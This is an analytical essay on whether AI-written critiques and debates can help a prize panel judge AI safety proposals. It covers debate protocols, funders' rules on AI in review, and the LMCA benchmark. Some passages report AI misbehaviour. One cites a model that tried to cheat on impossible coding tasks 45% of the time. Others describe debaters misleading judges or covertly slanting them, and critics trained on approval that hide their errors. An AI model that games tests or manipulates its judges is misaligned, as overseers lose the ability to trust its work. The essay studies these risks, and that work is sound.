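Debate can also fail on questions that do have right answers. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes tests in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, such as making ambiguous statements and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers changed the rules to stop them, and dealt with ambiguity by adding cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has continued. In a debate about the two-key proposal, the opponent could ask the advocate's copy which steps count as irreversible and later hold the advocate to the answer. People can't save copies of themselves, so in one version for human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the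 debate answered instead.

Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake. One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can establish that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater arguing that it has none picks a number X and claims that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without finding a factor, and nobody has a practical way to do that.

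Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why factors are so hard to find. Their general recipe is more worrying. The dishonest debater supports a false answer with a claim that has about an even chance of being true, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. In a version they worked out in formal logic, two rounds produce four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds would produce 1,024 claims, and a judge who checked 20 at random would have a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong.

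Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones to the judge. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about two of the physics problems, each had around 30 steps before it was half finished. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must have a mistake somewhere, which is what an honest opponent would say about an obfuscated one. The judge can't tell the two cases apart by requiring the opponent to find the mistake, because an honest opponent may be unable to.

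This matters for conceptual proposals because experts often know more than they can prove step by step. Barnes and Christiano argue that people can be justifiably confident in many conclusions they could not defend with a reasonably short argument a layperson could check. A physicist may distrust an approach after seeing many similar ones fail, and an AI safety researcher may distrust a proposal for the same reason. Debate gives neither an easy way to convey that experience to a judge.

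Barnes and Christiano built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. But they found it less clear how much the tactic helps dishonest debaters in free-form debates, where they can also be vague or change the subject. Most prize essays may also be too short to hide a mistake among many claims. The risk is greater for a long technical safety plan, or when a debater can keep adding supporting claims that the panel has no time to read.

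### Two attempts to get around the problem

One solution is to make the first debater write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that a second debater can then point to one mistaken step, and the judge needs to check only that step. Obfuscation doesn't work because the second debater can check every step. They call the method doubly efficient because it saves work for both the judge and the honest debater, which can win with a realistic amount of computing even against an opponent with unlimited computing.

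The result also extends to human judgments that vary from person to person. In one example, an AI reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out one study as flawed and predicts that 75% of people would agree with that decision. If the second AI challenges the prediction, human raters vote. The first AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

The number of judgments needed grows with the square of a number K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to people's judgments, but not with the length of the argument. If the chance that people say yes to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of reaching the conclusion must shift by less than K points. With the figures in the published protocol and K equal to 1, settling one disputed judgment would take millions of human votes. Proofs like this often use far larger numbers than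 a practical version would need, but a panel of five is still far smaller than the theorem requires.

Someone must also be able to write the complete argument in steps that people can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this requirement in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their method, the prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on it until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge. Alice gains points for correctly saying whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low, and more points for larger errors.

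Bob no longer needs to find the mistake. Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error again in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point, and after that by about 0.1, so Alice can't gain much from an error she can't find.

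For an honest Alice to win, her argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, suppose the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if

> chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. To remove the majority, a critic would have to overturn a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. In the worst case, a 25% chance of error in each favourable study could change the conclusion every time, so ρ is 4. An argument with 20 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 20, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 20% doubt about the conclusion.

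A higher ρ makes training much slower, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, this factor is 64 for the drug example and 8,000 for the 20-step chain. Many philosophical arguments rest on one long deduction, so they would do worse than proposals that rest on several independent reasons.

The method rejects a true argument when Alice can't find a stable way to present it, because the method has no way to distinguish such arguments from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. That makes sense when a mistake could mean training a dangerous AI, but on a prize panel it would bring back the bias towards rejection that the advocate was meant to correct.

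The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many debates. It shows that AI systems trained this way would learn to answer correctly if training works as the theory assumes, but it doesn't show that the judge will reach the right verdict in any particular debate. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

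### How much of a debate a judge has to read

Panels want to know how much of their time a debate would take. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematical version of this question in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must read from the question and the debate to be sure of reaching the right answer. For a question containing a million bits, that number can be only about 20.

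The method works like the written-out argument in doubly-efficient debate. Alice records the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and Bob gives the location of one that is wrong. The judge reads the location, then Alice's result for that step and the two inputs it depends on. For a calculation with m steps, this takes at most

> log₂(m) + 3

bits. A calculation with a million steps would therefore need about 23, of which 20 only tell the judge where to look. The judge ignores the rest of Alice's record, however long it is.

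This is good evidence that a judge doesn't need to read a whole debate to decide it correctly, at least in principle. But the measure covers only how much the judge reads, not how long the judge has to think. In the two-key debate, "companies would switch the rule off" could count as a single yes-or-no answer, even though a careful judge might spend a week on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They leave open how the count would change for realistic debaters, or for debates that require human value judgments.

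### When the last step has no right answer

All these methods save effort by leading the judge to a small final step, so they depend on the judge getting that step right. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal work of this kind treats human judgments as defining what is correct. At best, then, doubly-efficient debate lets a panel reach, with less effort, the verdict that its judges would have reached by carefully checking the whole argument, even if that verdict is wrong.

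Asking for more checks doesn't necessarily help. Zhang and colleagues analysed a procedure in which a person questions a single AI and may make mistakes when checking its answers. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. For example, if the person handles each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim that has to pass ten independent checks will pass them all only about 60% of the time. The analysis covers only statements that are definitely true or false, so it doesn't cover whether the two-key proposal deserves a prize.

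The caffeine example shows what could go wrong when judges vote on a question with no correct answer. If three of five judges think that companies would switch the two-key rule off, the debater who predicted 60% wins. Another panel might split the other way, and then a debater with a different prediction would win. Under these rules, the debaters learn to predict what the judges think, whether or not the judges have good reasons for thinking it. If judges share a bias, a debater can win by appealing to it, which is a form of judge hacking.

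Debate researchers recognise that this is a separate problem. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open the question of whether their results could hold with a judge who gets some questions wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements. A panel would therefore still have to make forecasts and value judgments even if obfuscation were completely solved.

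Debates can also influence judges in ways that the verdict doesn't reveal. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) showed mathematically that a debater can often choose among several honest ways to win, and use that choice to pursue another goal. Suppose an AI could defeat the two-key proposal with either of two true objections, one of which also makes a rival company look careless. It could choose that objection every time and still win. The effect in one debate might be tiny, but they found that the information passed on this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A panel that uses the same AI for every entry may judge the early ones correctly but still have a slanted view of the field by the time it reaches the last.

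## The case for keeping assessment in human hands

Some research funders avoid these problems by keeping AI out of assessment. Like a prize panel, they judge written plans that nobody has carried out yet, and many are also short of reviewers. Their rules are the most detailed version of the view that people should judge proposals.

### The European Research Council's rules

The European Research Council (ERC) funds basic research across Europe. According to the minutes of its *102nd plenary meeting* (2026), one of its 2025 competitions selected 349 proposals, a success rate of 11.3%, which implies about 3,100 submissions. In March 2026 the ERC issued guidelines on what its reviewers may do with AI, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), based on two principles, non-delegation and confidentiality.

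Under the non-delegation principle, reviewers may not have an AI understand or evaluate a proposal for them. They may not use an AI summary in place of the full text, because they would then not be evaluating the work as the applicant described it. They also may not ask an AI to assess a proposal's merit or draft a review for them to edit. They can use AI to improve their wording, but not to generate arguments.

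The ERC even forbids reviewers to ask an AI whether a review they have written misses anything important. This is the mildest help an AI critic could give, since the reviewer has already read the proposal and formed an opinion. Leike's argument for critiques also seems most convincing here, because the AI only has to point out what the reviewer overlooked. The ERC holds that deciding what is important is part of the reviewer's judgment. This reasoning makes more sense for a conceptual proposal than for code. Whether code has a bug doesn't depend on who finds it, but a reviewer who decides that false refusals are the main problem with the two-key proposal has already done much of the judging.

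Confidentiality is a separate reason to keep assessment in human hands. A reviewer who uploads a proposal to an online chatbot discloses the applicant's ideas to the company that runs it. Running a model on the reviewer's own computer would avoid this, but the ERC forbids AI assessments of merit "regardless of data privacy settings". A prize could deal with confidentiality by asking entrants for permission, but this would not satisfy the non-delegation principle.

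The ERC doesn't mention steelmen or debates, but its rules would stop a reviewer from requesting any of the four aids. The table applies them to the two-key proposal.

| What the reviewer asks an AI | Aid | Under the ERC's rules |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with this proposal? | Critique | Forbidden, because the AI assesses merit and generates arguments |
| What is the best case for it? | Steelman | Forbidden, because the AI interprets the proposal and generates arguments |
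| Will you argue both sides while I judge? | Debate | Forbidden, because the AI generates arguments about merit |
| Will you defend it while I ask questions? | Consultancy | Forbidden, because the AI generates arguments about merit |
| Do AI systems from different companies make the same mistakes? | None | Allowed, as a search for information on the topic |

The question in the last row could lead the reviewer to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that models share errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. A good critique of the two-key proposal would consist mostly of this finding. But the reviewer had to notice that the proposal depends on independent faults before asking the question. Supporters of AI critiques want AI to notice this, while the ERC wants the reviewer to.

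Other funders have similar rules. The Australian Research Council (ARC, 2026) tells assessors not to use AI to help them form an opinion of an application's quality. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, does not let assessors use AI to understand, summarise or evaluate an application (*Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*). The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) is more permissive. Its *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews* allow reviewers to use AI tools if they disclose their use and prevent the tools from storing or training on the proposal.

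The ERC is more lenient with applicants than with reviewers. In a position statement that it has since updated, the ERC (2023) accepted that researchers use AI to brainstorm and revise text, as long as they take full responsibility for the proposal. Its president, Maria Leptin, called a ban on writing proposals with AI "unpoliceable", as Science|Business reported in *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation* (2024). A ban on reviewing with AI is also hard to police, but the case for it is stronger because a panel will check an applicant's AI-assisted argument, while often nobody checks a reviewer's.

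### When the organiser supplies the critique

The ERC wrote its guidelines for reviewers and did not say whether the ERC itself could give them an AI-written critique. Its non-delegation principle is broad enough to rule this out, since it applies whenever an AI is asked to evaluate a proposal, but all its examples are about what reviewers do.

British funders distinguish more clearly between reviewers and organisers. In the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, they tell reviewers not to put applications into generative AI tools to develop their reviews. The funders may process applications with secure AI tools but do not use generative AI to make funding decisions. They do not say whether processing could include writing a critique. If it could, a funder might give reviewers an AI critique that they were not allowed to generate themselves.

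There are good reasons to treat critiques supplied by the organiser differently from those judges generate themselves. An organiser can use the same model and instructions for every entry, which makes it easier to treat like entries alike, and can tell entrants in advance and let them answer the critique. If judges write their own prompts, one might ask for fatal flaws and another for suggestions, and nobody else would know.

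Relying on the same AI critique also gives every judge the same mistakes. Suppose five judges each get 20% of entries wrong, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would be wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five instead followed an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, the panel would be too, even though the AI errs half as often as any one judge. Real judges share some biases and would not follow a critique blindly, so the loss would be smaller. Organisers could reduce it further by having judges record a verdict before they see the critique.

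### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

The ERC bases its rules on who should judge, not on how well AI judges. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about AI work that looks excellent. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute and includes Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate. The paper argues that AI agents doing the research needed to make later AI systems safe could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

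Bowkis and colleagues start by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree about it, as with proving a theorem. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, though people may still be good at judging it. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to say exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

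Adding judges helps only if their mistakes tend to cancel out, and systematic mistakes don't. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, so consulting more of them would not have corrected the mistake. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 eventually changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think science has often recovered from bad judgment this way, but that it does so less well where hypotheses are hard to test.

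They expect AI to make these errors harder to catch. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss. Suppose a critic makes 100 objections, 60 correct and 40 mistaken, and judges can recognise 30 of the mistaken ones. If training stops the critic from making those 30, the share that are correct rises from 60% to 86%. This is an improvement, but the judges' checking, which used to remove three-quarters of the mistakes, now removes none. Judges who assume they still catch most mistakes may trust the critic too much.

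A critic rewarded for convincing judges that it has found a fatal flaw has the strongest incentive to mislead them when the entry has none, because it can't succeed any other way. As a rough parallel from coding, Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4.7, a model from early 2026, tried to cheat 45% of the time on tasks that were impossible to complete. Organisers could reduce the incentive by rewarding a critic for reporting that it has found nothing serious.

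AI may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test of whether another AI is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the AI being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not check for it. Reviewers may also have less time for each piece of work, because AI can produce so much of it.

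Different AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for ten language models acting as judges. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no tendency to err together and 1 means erring on exactly the same cases. If all ten were equally accurate and every pair had that correlation, averaging their verdicts would be about as informative as averaging three or four independent ones. Averaging the verdicts of a hundred such models would still be less informative than averaging five independent ones. A panel that asks several AI systems for critiques should therefore not treat their agreement as strong confirmation.

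### From alignment research to a panel's critiques

Bowkis and colleagues compare the people overseeing advanced AI research to a funding body evaluating the results of a grant, though they do not discuss prizes. In their comparison, the AI has done the research being assessed. Extending their argument to AI-written critiques requires also assuming that people are systematically bad at judging the critiques and that training has rewarded the critic for human approval.

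How well people judge a critique depends on what it says. A judge can check a critique's arithmetic about the two-key proposal, but might well be biased in judging whether companies would switch the rule off. Without ground truth, nobody can measure that bias. The assumption about training is easier to check. It holds for CriticGPT, although its raters could check critiques against planted bugs, and raters of critiques of philosophy essays would have less to check against.

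A panel also has less at stake. Bowkis and colleagues worry about an error that leads a company to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone can correct it. If a panel wrongly rejects an essay, the author can publish it elsewhere, and if it rewards a bad one, other people can criticise it.

The argument also applies to the entries. If an entrant writes with an AI trained on human approval, the essay's remaining flaws may be ones that judges tend to miss. Unaided judges would then do worse than they did with essays written by people. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust both the entry and the critique, but it doesn't show that a panel would do better without the critique.

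Bowkis and colleagues want AI agents that perform these tasks reliably, and do not propose relying on unaided people either. They name two leading candidates for training such agents, which are scalable oversight and training on tasks that are easier to check in the hope that the skill carries over. They think better-trained judges and adversarial review will probably not be enough, because human judgment is limited. They also doubt that existing debate methods can combine many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

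However, they say that splitting up a hard question is useful if people can judge the smaller questions more reliably than the original one, even when nobody can look up the answers. The two-key debate may meet this condition, since it is probably easier to judge whether companies would tolerate a daily stoppage than whether the whole proposal deserves a prize.

### Whether it is enough that a human decides

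Supporters of AI aids often reply that a person would still make the decision. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for AI-assisted peer review in machine learning, describes this arrangement as the most defensible for now, given the number of submissions and the limits of current models.

In *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review*, Bhardwaj (2026) concedes that AI could free reviewers to concentrate on harder judgments. But he thinks helping a reviewer is hard to distinguish from writing the review. When a reviewer makes only small changes to an AI's draft, it is unclear whose judgment the review expresses. Aids can also affect people who never see them. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) points out that automated signals direct reviewers' attention and create incentives for authors even when people oversee them. If entrants learn that a prize's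 AI critic always flags missing estimates, they will add estimates, whether or not these improve the argument.

Philosophers had a similar argument in the comments on Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*. One commenter argued that a reviewer who uses AI to flag possible errors and then checks them is more reliable than either the reviewer or the AI alone. Brian Weatherson replied that a ban could still be the right policy. Some reviews might improve with AI, but average quality could fall if too many reviewers went from double-checking with it to letting it write the review. He compared the ban to a speed limit, which also applies to people who could drive faster safely. The commenter answered that lazy reviewers would write poor reviews anyway, so a ban would mostly hold back conscientious ones. Weatherson's argument is weaker against critiques that the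 organiser supplies, because judges can't use a fixed critique to request a finished review, though they can still copy it.

Unaided panels also set a low standard for AI aids to match. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, examined 2,267 recent British grant applications and found an average correlation of only 0.38 between two panel members' scores and 0.24 between two reviewers' scores. Experts can reasonably disagree about a proposal, but with correlations this low, an applicant's chances depend a good deal on who reads it. Bhardwaj accepts that human review is flawed and wants institutions to invest in training and recognising reviewers instead. This might make reviewers better or more willing, but it would take too long to help a small prize with a deadline.

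### Objections that better models would not remove

Some objections depend on how good AI is. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that "today's AI systems" should not write paper reviews and warns about invented claims and bias. One Daily Nous commenter asked Claude Opus 4.6 to evaluate a rough draft that ignored a major body of relevant work. The model missed the problem and called the paper publishable after minor revisions. A better model might catch it. Errors that models share may be harder to fix, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. More capable models may still make fewer mistakes overall.

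The case for human accountability holds however capable the model is. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) assumes that AI has overtaken people at science, yet still recommends that a human reviewer whose name the editor knows evaluate the central argument and answer for the recommendation. On this view, peer review is partly a way to find out whether other people can understand a contribution and whether it matters to them. An AI could predict their responses, but it could not understand or care on their behalf.

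Organisers can test whether judges are able to answer for a verdict by asking them to explain it. A judge who read about shared training data in a critique would pass by explaining why it undermines the two-key proposal's one-in-ten-thousand claim, but not by saying only that the critique seemed decisive. Judges can therefore use critiques and still be accountable in this sense. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) is more cautious and suggests that rules for peer review should separate help with understanding a paper from the writing of critiques, where it may matter more that a person owns the judgment.

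Entrants may also feel owed a human reader. *Here is a revised version of your review with improved clarity* (2025), from the newsletter Ctrl. Alt. Tim, argues that authors submit work to get comments from their peers, and that without those comments "the entire social contract of peer review is gone". A philosophy student who suspected that an AI had written a referee report told Daily Nous that anyone who wanted an AI's feedback could ask for it without waiting months for a journal.

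Applicants have made this complaint. A Polish company alleged that outside experts had used AI to assess its unsuccessful bid for EU funding. The European Ombudsman found no grounds to reopen the case but began a wider inquiry, according to Digital Watch's *European ombudsman opens probe into AI use in EU funding reviews*. CRANE, a research network supported by UKRI, used AI to reject half the proposals in a funding round and agreed to redo the round after a backlash, as Times Higher Education reported in *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

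An AI critique doesn't violate an entrant's claim to a human reader if a judge also reads the entry. But the critique adds to the judge's reading, so it saves time only if it makes the entry quicker to judge. If the panel reads critiques in place of some entries, those entrants have no human reader, however good the critiques are. What the panel owes entrants depends partly on what it promised them. FLF's entrants knew the limits on judges' attention in advance, so they had less reason to expect a full reading than someone who submits a paper to a philosophy journal.

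## Can AI write and recognise good objections to conceptual arguments?

Whether AI-written critiques help a panel depends first on their quality. If the judges see every critique, the panel relies on the AI's ability to write good ones. A second AI could remove the weak critiques first, but this helps only if it can tell which ones are weak. Researchers have measured AI's ability to recognise good critiques much more thoroughly than its ability to write them. They have mostly used a dataset built by Cooper and colleagues, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation).

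### How LMCA rates a critique

Each item in LMCA consists of a position text, a critique of it, and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. The September 2025 version has 951 critiques of 442 positions on topics such as decision theory, ethics, politics and AI safety. AI models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper, the lead author, rated nearly all 951, and five other people rated some.

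Raters score six qualities from 0 to 1. The examples in the table are invented.

| Quality | What it measures | A critique of the two-key proposal that does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | "The proposal should name the two companies." |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks | "The systems might share faults", with no reason given |
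| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | "The first system could delete its backups unsupervised." |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what it means | "A second key is only ever the first key again." |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument | Two paragraphs on how complex AI safety is |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one problem | An attack on the odds, then a separate one on the cost of delays |

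A high score for dead weight is bad. The single-issue score only describes the critique, since there is nothing wrong with raising two problems.

The seventh rating is an overall score, for which raters multiply strength by centrality and then adjust for things like insight, clarity and errors. The product estimates the fraction of a reader's confidence in the position that the critique should remove. Suppose a position has two independent reasons for its conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. A critique that completely refutes one reason lowers this to 50%, which removes a third of the original confidence, so the product should be about 0.33.

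Raters multiply the two scores because it is often unclear which claim a critique attacks. Suppose a critic objects that the two-key proposal leaves out who will pay for the second system, and that a safety plan without a budget is worthless. One rater might see an attack on the whole plan that barely succeeds, and give it 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another might see a successful attack on a minor omission, and give it 0.1 for centrality and 1 for strength. Both products are 0.1. Similarly, one rater gave the critique of approval voting 0.5 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94, but the products are almost the same.

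Some of the detailed rules would suit a prize panel better than others. Raters give no strength to appeals to authority, such as the fact that most philosophers reject a view, and almost none to a general complaint that a position doesn't justify its claims. If a critique makes one correct argument and nine wrong ones, the product is usually the same as for the correct argument alone. The wrong arguments lower the critique's correctness and may lower its overall score, but a judge in a hurry might care about them much more, because reading all ten takes time.

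Under another rule, a critique that finds a loophole in a proposed method can score highly even if the loophole would be easy to close. The objection that the two-key proposal lets the first system keep resubmitting refused plans would therefore score well, although one extra sentence in the proposal would answer it. This rule suits a panel that judges entries as written, but a panel that judges each idea at its best would have to discount such objections.

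### How closely models match the experts

To test a model, Cooper and colleagues asked it to rate the critiques and compared its overall scores with Emery Cooper's. Their main measure in 2025 was a ranking error, which they calculated from pairs of critiques of the same position. If the expert gave the better critique a score of h₁ and the worse one h₂, the model's error on that pair is

> 0 if the model ranks them in the same order
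> (h₁ − h₂) / 2 if the model gives them equal scores
> h₁ − h₂ if the model ranks them the wrong way round

They averaged these errors over the pairs for each position, then over all positions. If the expert's scores are 0.45 and 0.43, reversing their order counts as an error of only 0.02, which is reasonable because such a small difference may be noise.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. A few small models did no better than chance. Newer and larger models generally ranked critiques better. Extended reasoning made little difference and sometimes made results worse. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over well to judging critiques.

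Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, made a bad mistake on the argument about Aunt Dahlia. It gave 0.9 to the weak critique, which three experts had rated at or near zero. According to that critique, the premise about what she believes contains a moral claim, but somebody who thinks that nobody ever morally ought to do anything could still accept the premise. The model's written reasoning included the point that the premise describes a belief, but it treated the premise as moral because the belief has moral content. The model gave the critique full marks for centrality and correctness.

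Cooper and colleagues call this one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, but a fairly typical one, because the model reached the wrong conclusion after little reasoning. They found that showing models a few rated examples first could make them reason more carefully and avoid some of these failures.

A mistake like this might not affect the ranking error. If Opus 4 gave the good critique of the same argument 0.95, it would rank the two correctly and its error on the pair would be zero. The correct ranking wouldn't help a panel whose AI had written only the bad critique, because the panel would need to know whether that critique was good enough to read.

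The experts agreed with each other more than the models agreed with them. Four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, two more rated some of them, and the group then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their ratings. On a measure that combines all the scores, the raters' initial ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, while GPT-5's differed by 0.169. This comparison somewhat favours the experts, because their own ratings went into the average.

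The discussions resolved most of the large disagreements, but three remained. In one, the position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four raters gave the critique overall scores from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have considered the objection. A panel's judges could easily disagree in the same way about any familiar objection.

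Before the discussions, Emery Cooper also checked most of her ratings a second time, with access to the best AI judges' ratings. The average distance between her ratings and the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She thought nearly all of the benefit came from looking again rather than from the AI ratings. This is one person's impression, but a panel can recheck its ratings without any AI.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

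By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 expert ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined LMCA with two other tests into a single score from 0 to 100, where 0 means random guessing.

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rate critiques as the experts did | About 85 |
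| ACCoRD | 20% | Give logically consistent beliefs and preferences on conceptual questions | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answer 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory | About 100 |

ACCoRD might ask a model for the probability of a claim, then ask another copy of the model for the probability that this claim and a second one are both true. The second answer should never be higher than the first. DTBench mostly covers situations in which something can predict the model's behaviour or the model interacts with near copies of itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that random guessing would get 40% of DTBench's questions right.

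The ceiling for LMCA is below 100 because even a perfect judge of arguments would not reproduce the noise in human ratings. With the weights in the table, the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Its maker, Anthropic, also collaborated on the index. The leading models' scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off, so models released since August have probably done better. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027.

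A panel choosing a model to screen critiques should look at its LMCA score rather than the whole index, because a high score on DTBench can make up for weaker judgment of arguments. DTBench is nearly solved, with Claude Fable 5 getting 98% of the questions right. Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the index, which would require at least about 56 on LMCA even with perfect scores on the other two tests. Its LMCA score was still well below 85.

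According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is now the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. It used to measure ranking error, so the 2025 and 2026 results are not directly comparable. A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, but it doesn't show whether the model is too generous. For example, a model that halved every expert rating and added 0.5 would correlate perfectly with the experts, yet it would give a worthless critique 0.5 and a middling one 0.75. A panel would need to compare some of the model's ratings with its own before telling the model to discard everything below 0.7.

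### Training a model to reject bad critiques

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026), by the team behind LMCA, tested whether expert ratings could also make a model a better judge. The team had Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Its score for a critique was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The team then trained the model to put most of the probability near the expert's rating. Asking for one digit made this training possible, because the experts had rated every critique but written few explanations that a model could learn from.

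The team repeated the training with five different divisions of the data, each time testing the model on critiques it had not seen. It improved every time and closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. In one of the five test sets, 100 critiques had expert ratings of 0.1 or lower:

| Who wrote the worthless critiques | Number | Original model's average score | Scored 0.9 or more by the original model | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
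|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The trained model's ranking error also fell. This error depends only on the order of the scores, so the model had become better at telling critiques apart. Giving everything lower scores could have produced the 0% result, but not this improvement. Further training on one of the five divisions reduced the ranking error from 0.076 to 0.053, compared with 0.111 before any training. The team had only a few hundred rated critiques to train on, which suggests that a modest number of expert ratings can improve a judge considerably.

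The table is only weak evidence that the original model was misled by fluent, confident AI writing. The percentages correspond to only about 17 of the 58 AI-written critiques and 4 of the 42 human-written ones. There is also a selection effect in the AI-written critiques. Cooper and colleagues generated a large number, had their best AI judges rate them, and picked mainly from those that the judges disagreed about or rated highly, including some that the judges rated highly by mistake.

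An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 worthless critiques and a judge overrates 50 of them. If the dataset includes those 50 but only 50 of the other 950, the judge will seem to overrate half of the AI's worthless critiques, when it actually overrates 5%. The effect in LMCA should be weaker, because Cooper and colleagues did not choose critiques specifically to fool Qwen 3.6-27B, but it could still explain some or all of the gap between 29% and 10%.

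The team also reworded the critiques to test whether the model had only learned to recognise a writing style. The trained model kept its advantage over the original model, and both gave the reworded critiques nearly the same scores as before, so the exact wording seems to matter little. But a reworded critique can still sound just as confident, so this test doesn't rule out every superficial cue. On Mandarin translations, the trained model did worse than the original model on two of the five test sets. The team thinks this may be partly because they stopped training too early. On one of the other three sets, longer training reduced the model's ranking error on the translations from 0.084 to 0.055.

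### How often AI-written counterexamples work

Measuring how well AI writes objections is harder, because an expert has to spend several minutes judging each new one. Cooper and colleagues describe a quicker method. One model writes a new objection to a position, and a second model rates it after seeing experts' ratings of existing objections to the same position. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, but the first model could also score well by finding objections that the second overrates. As of August 2026, the index did not include a score for writing objections.

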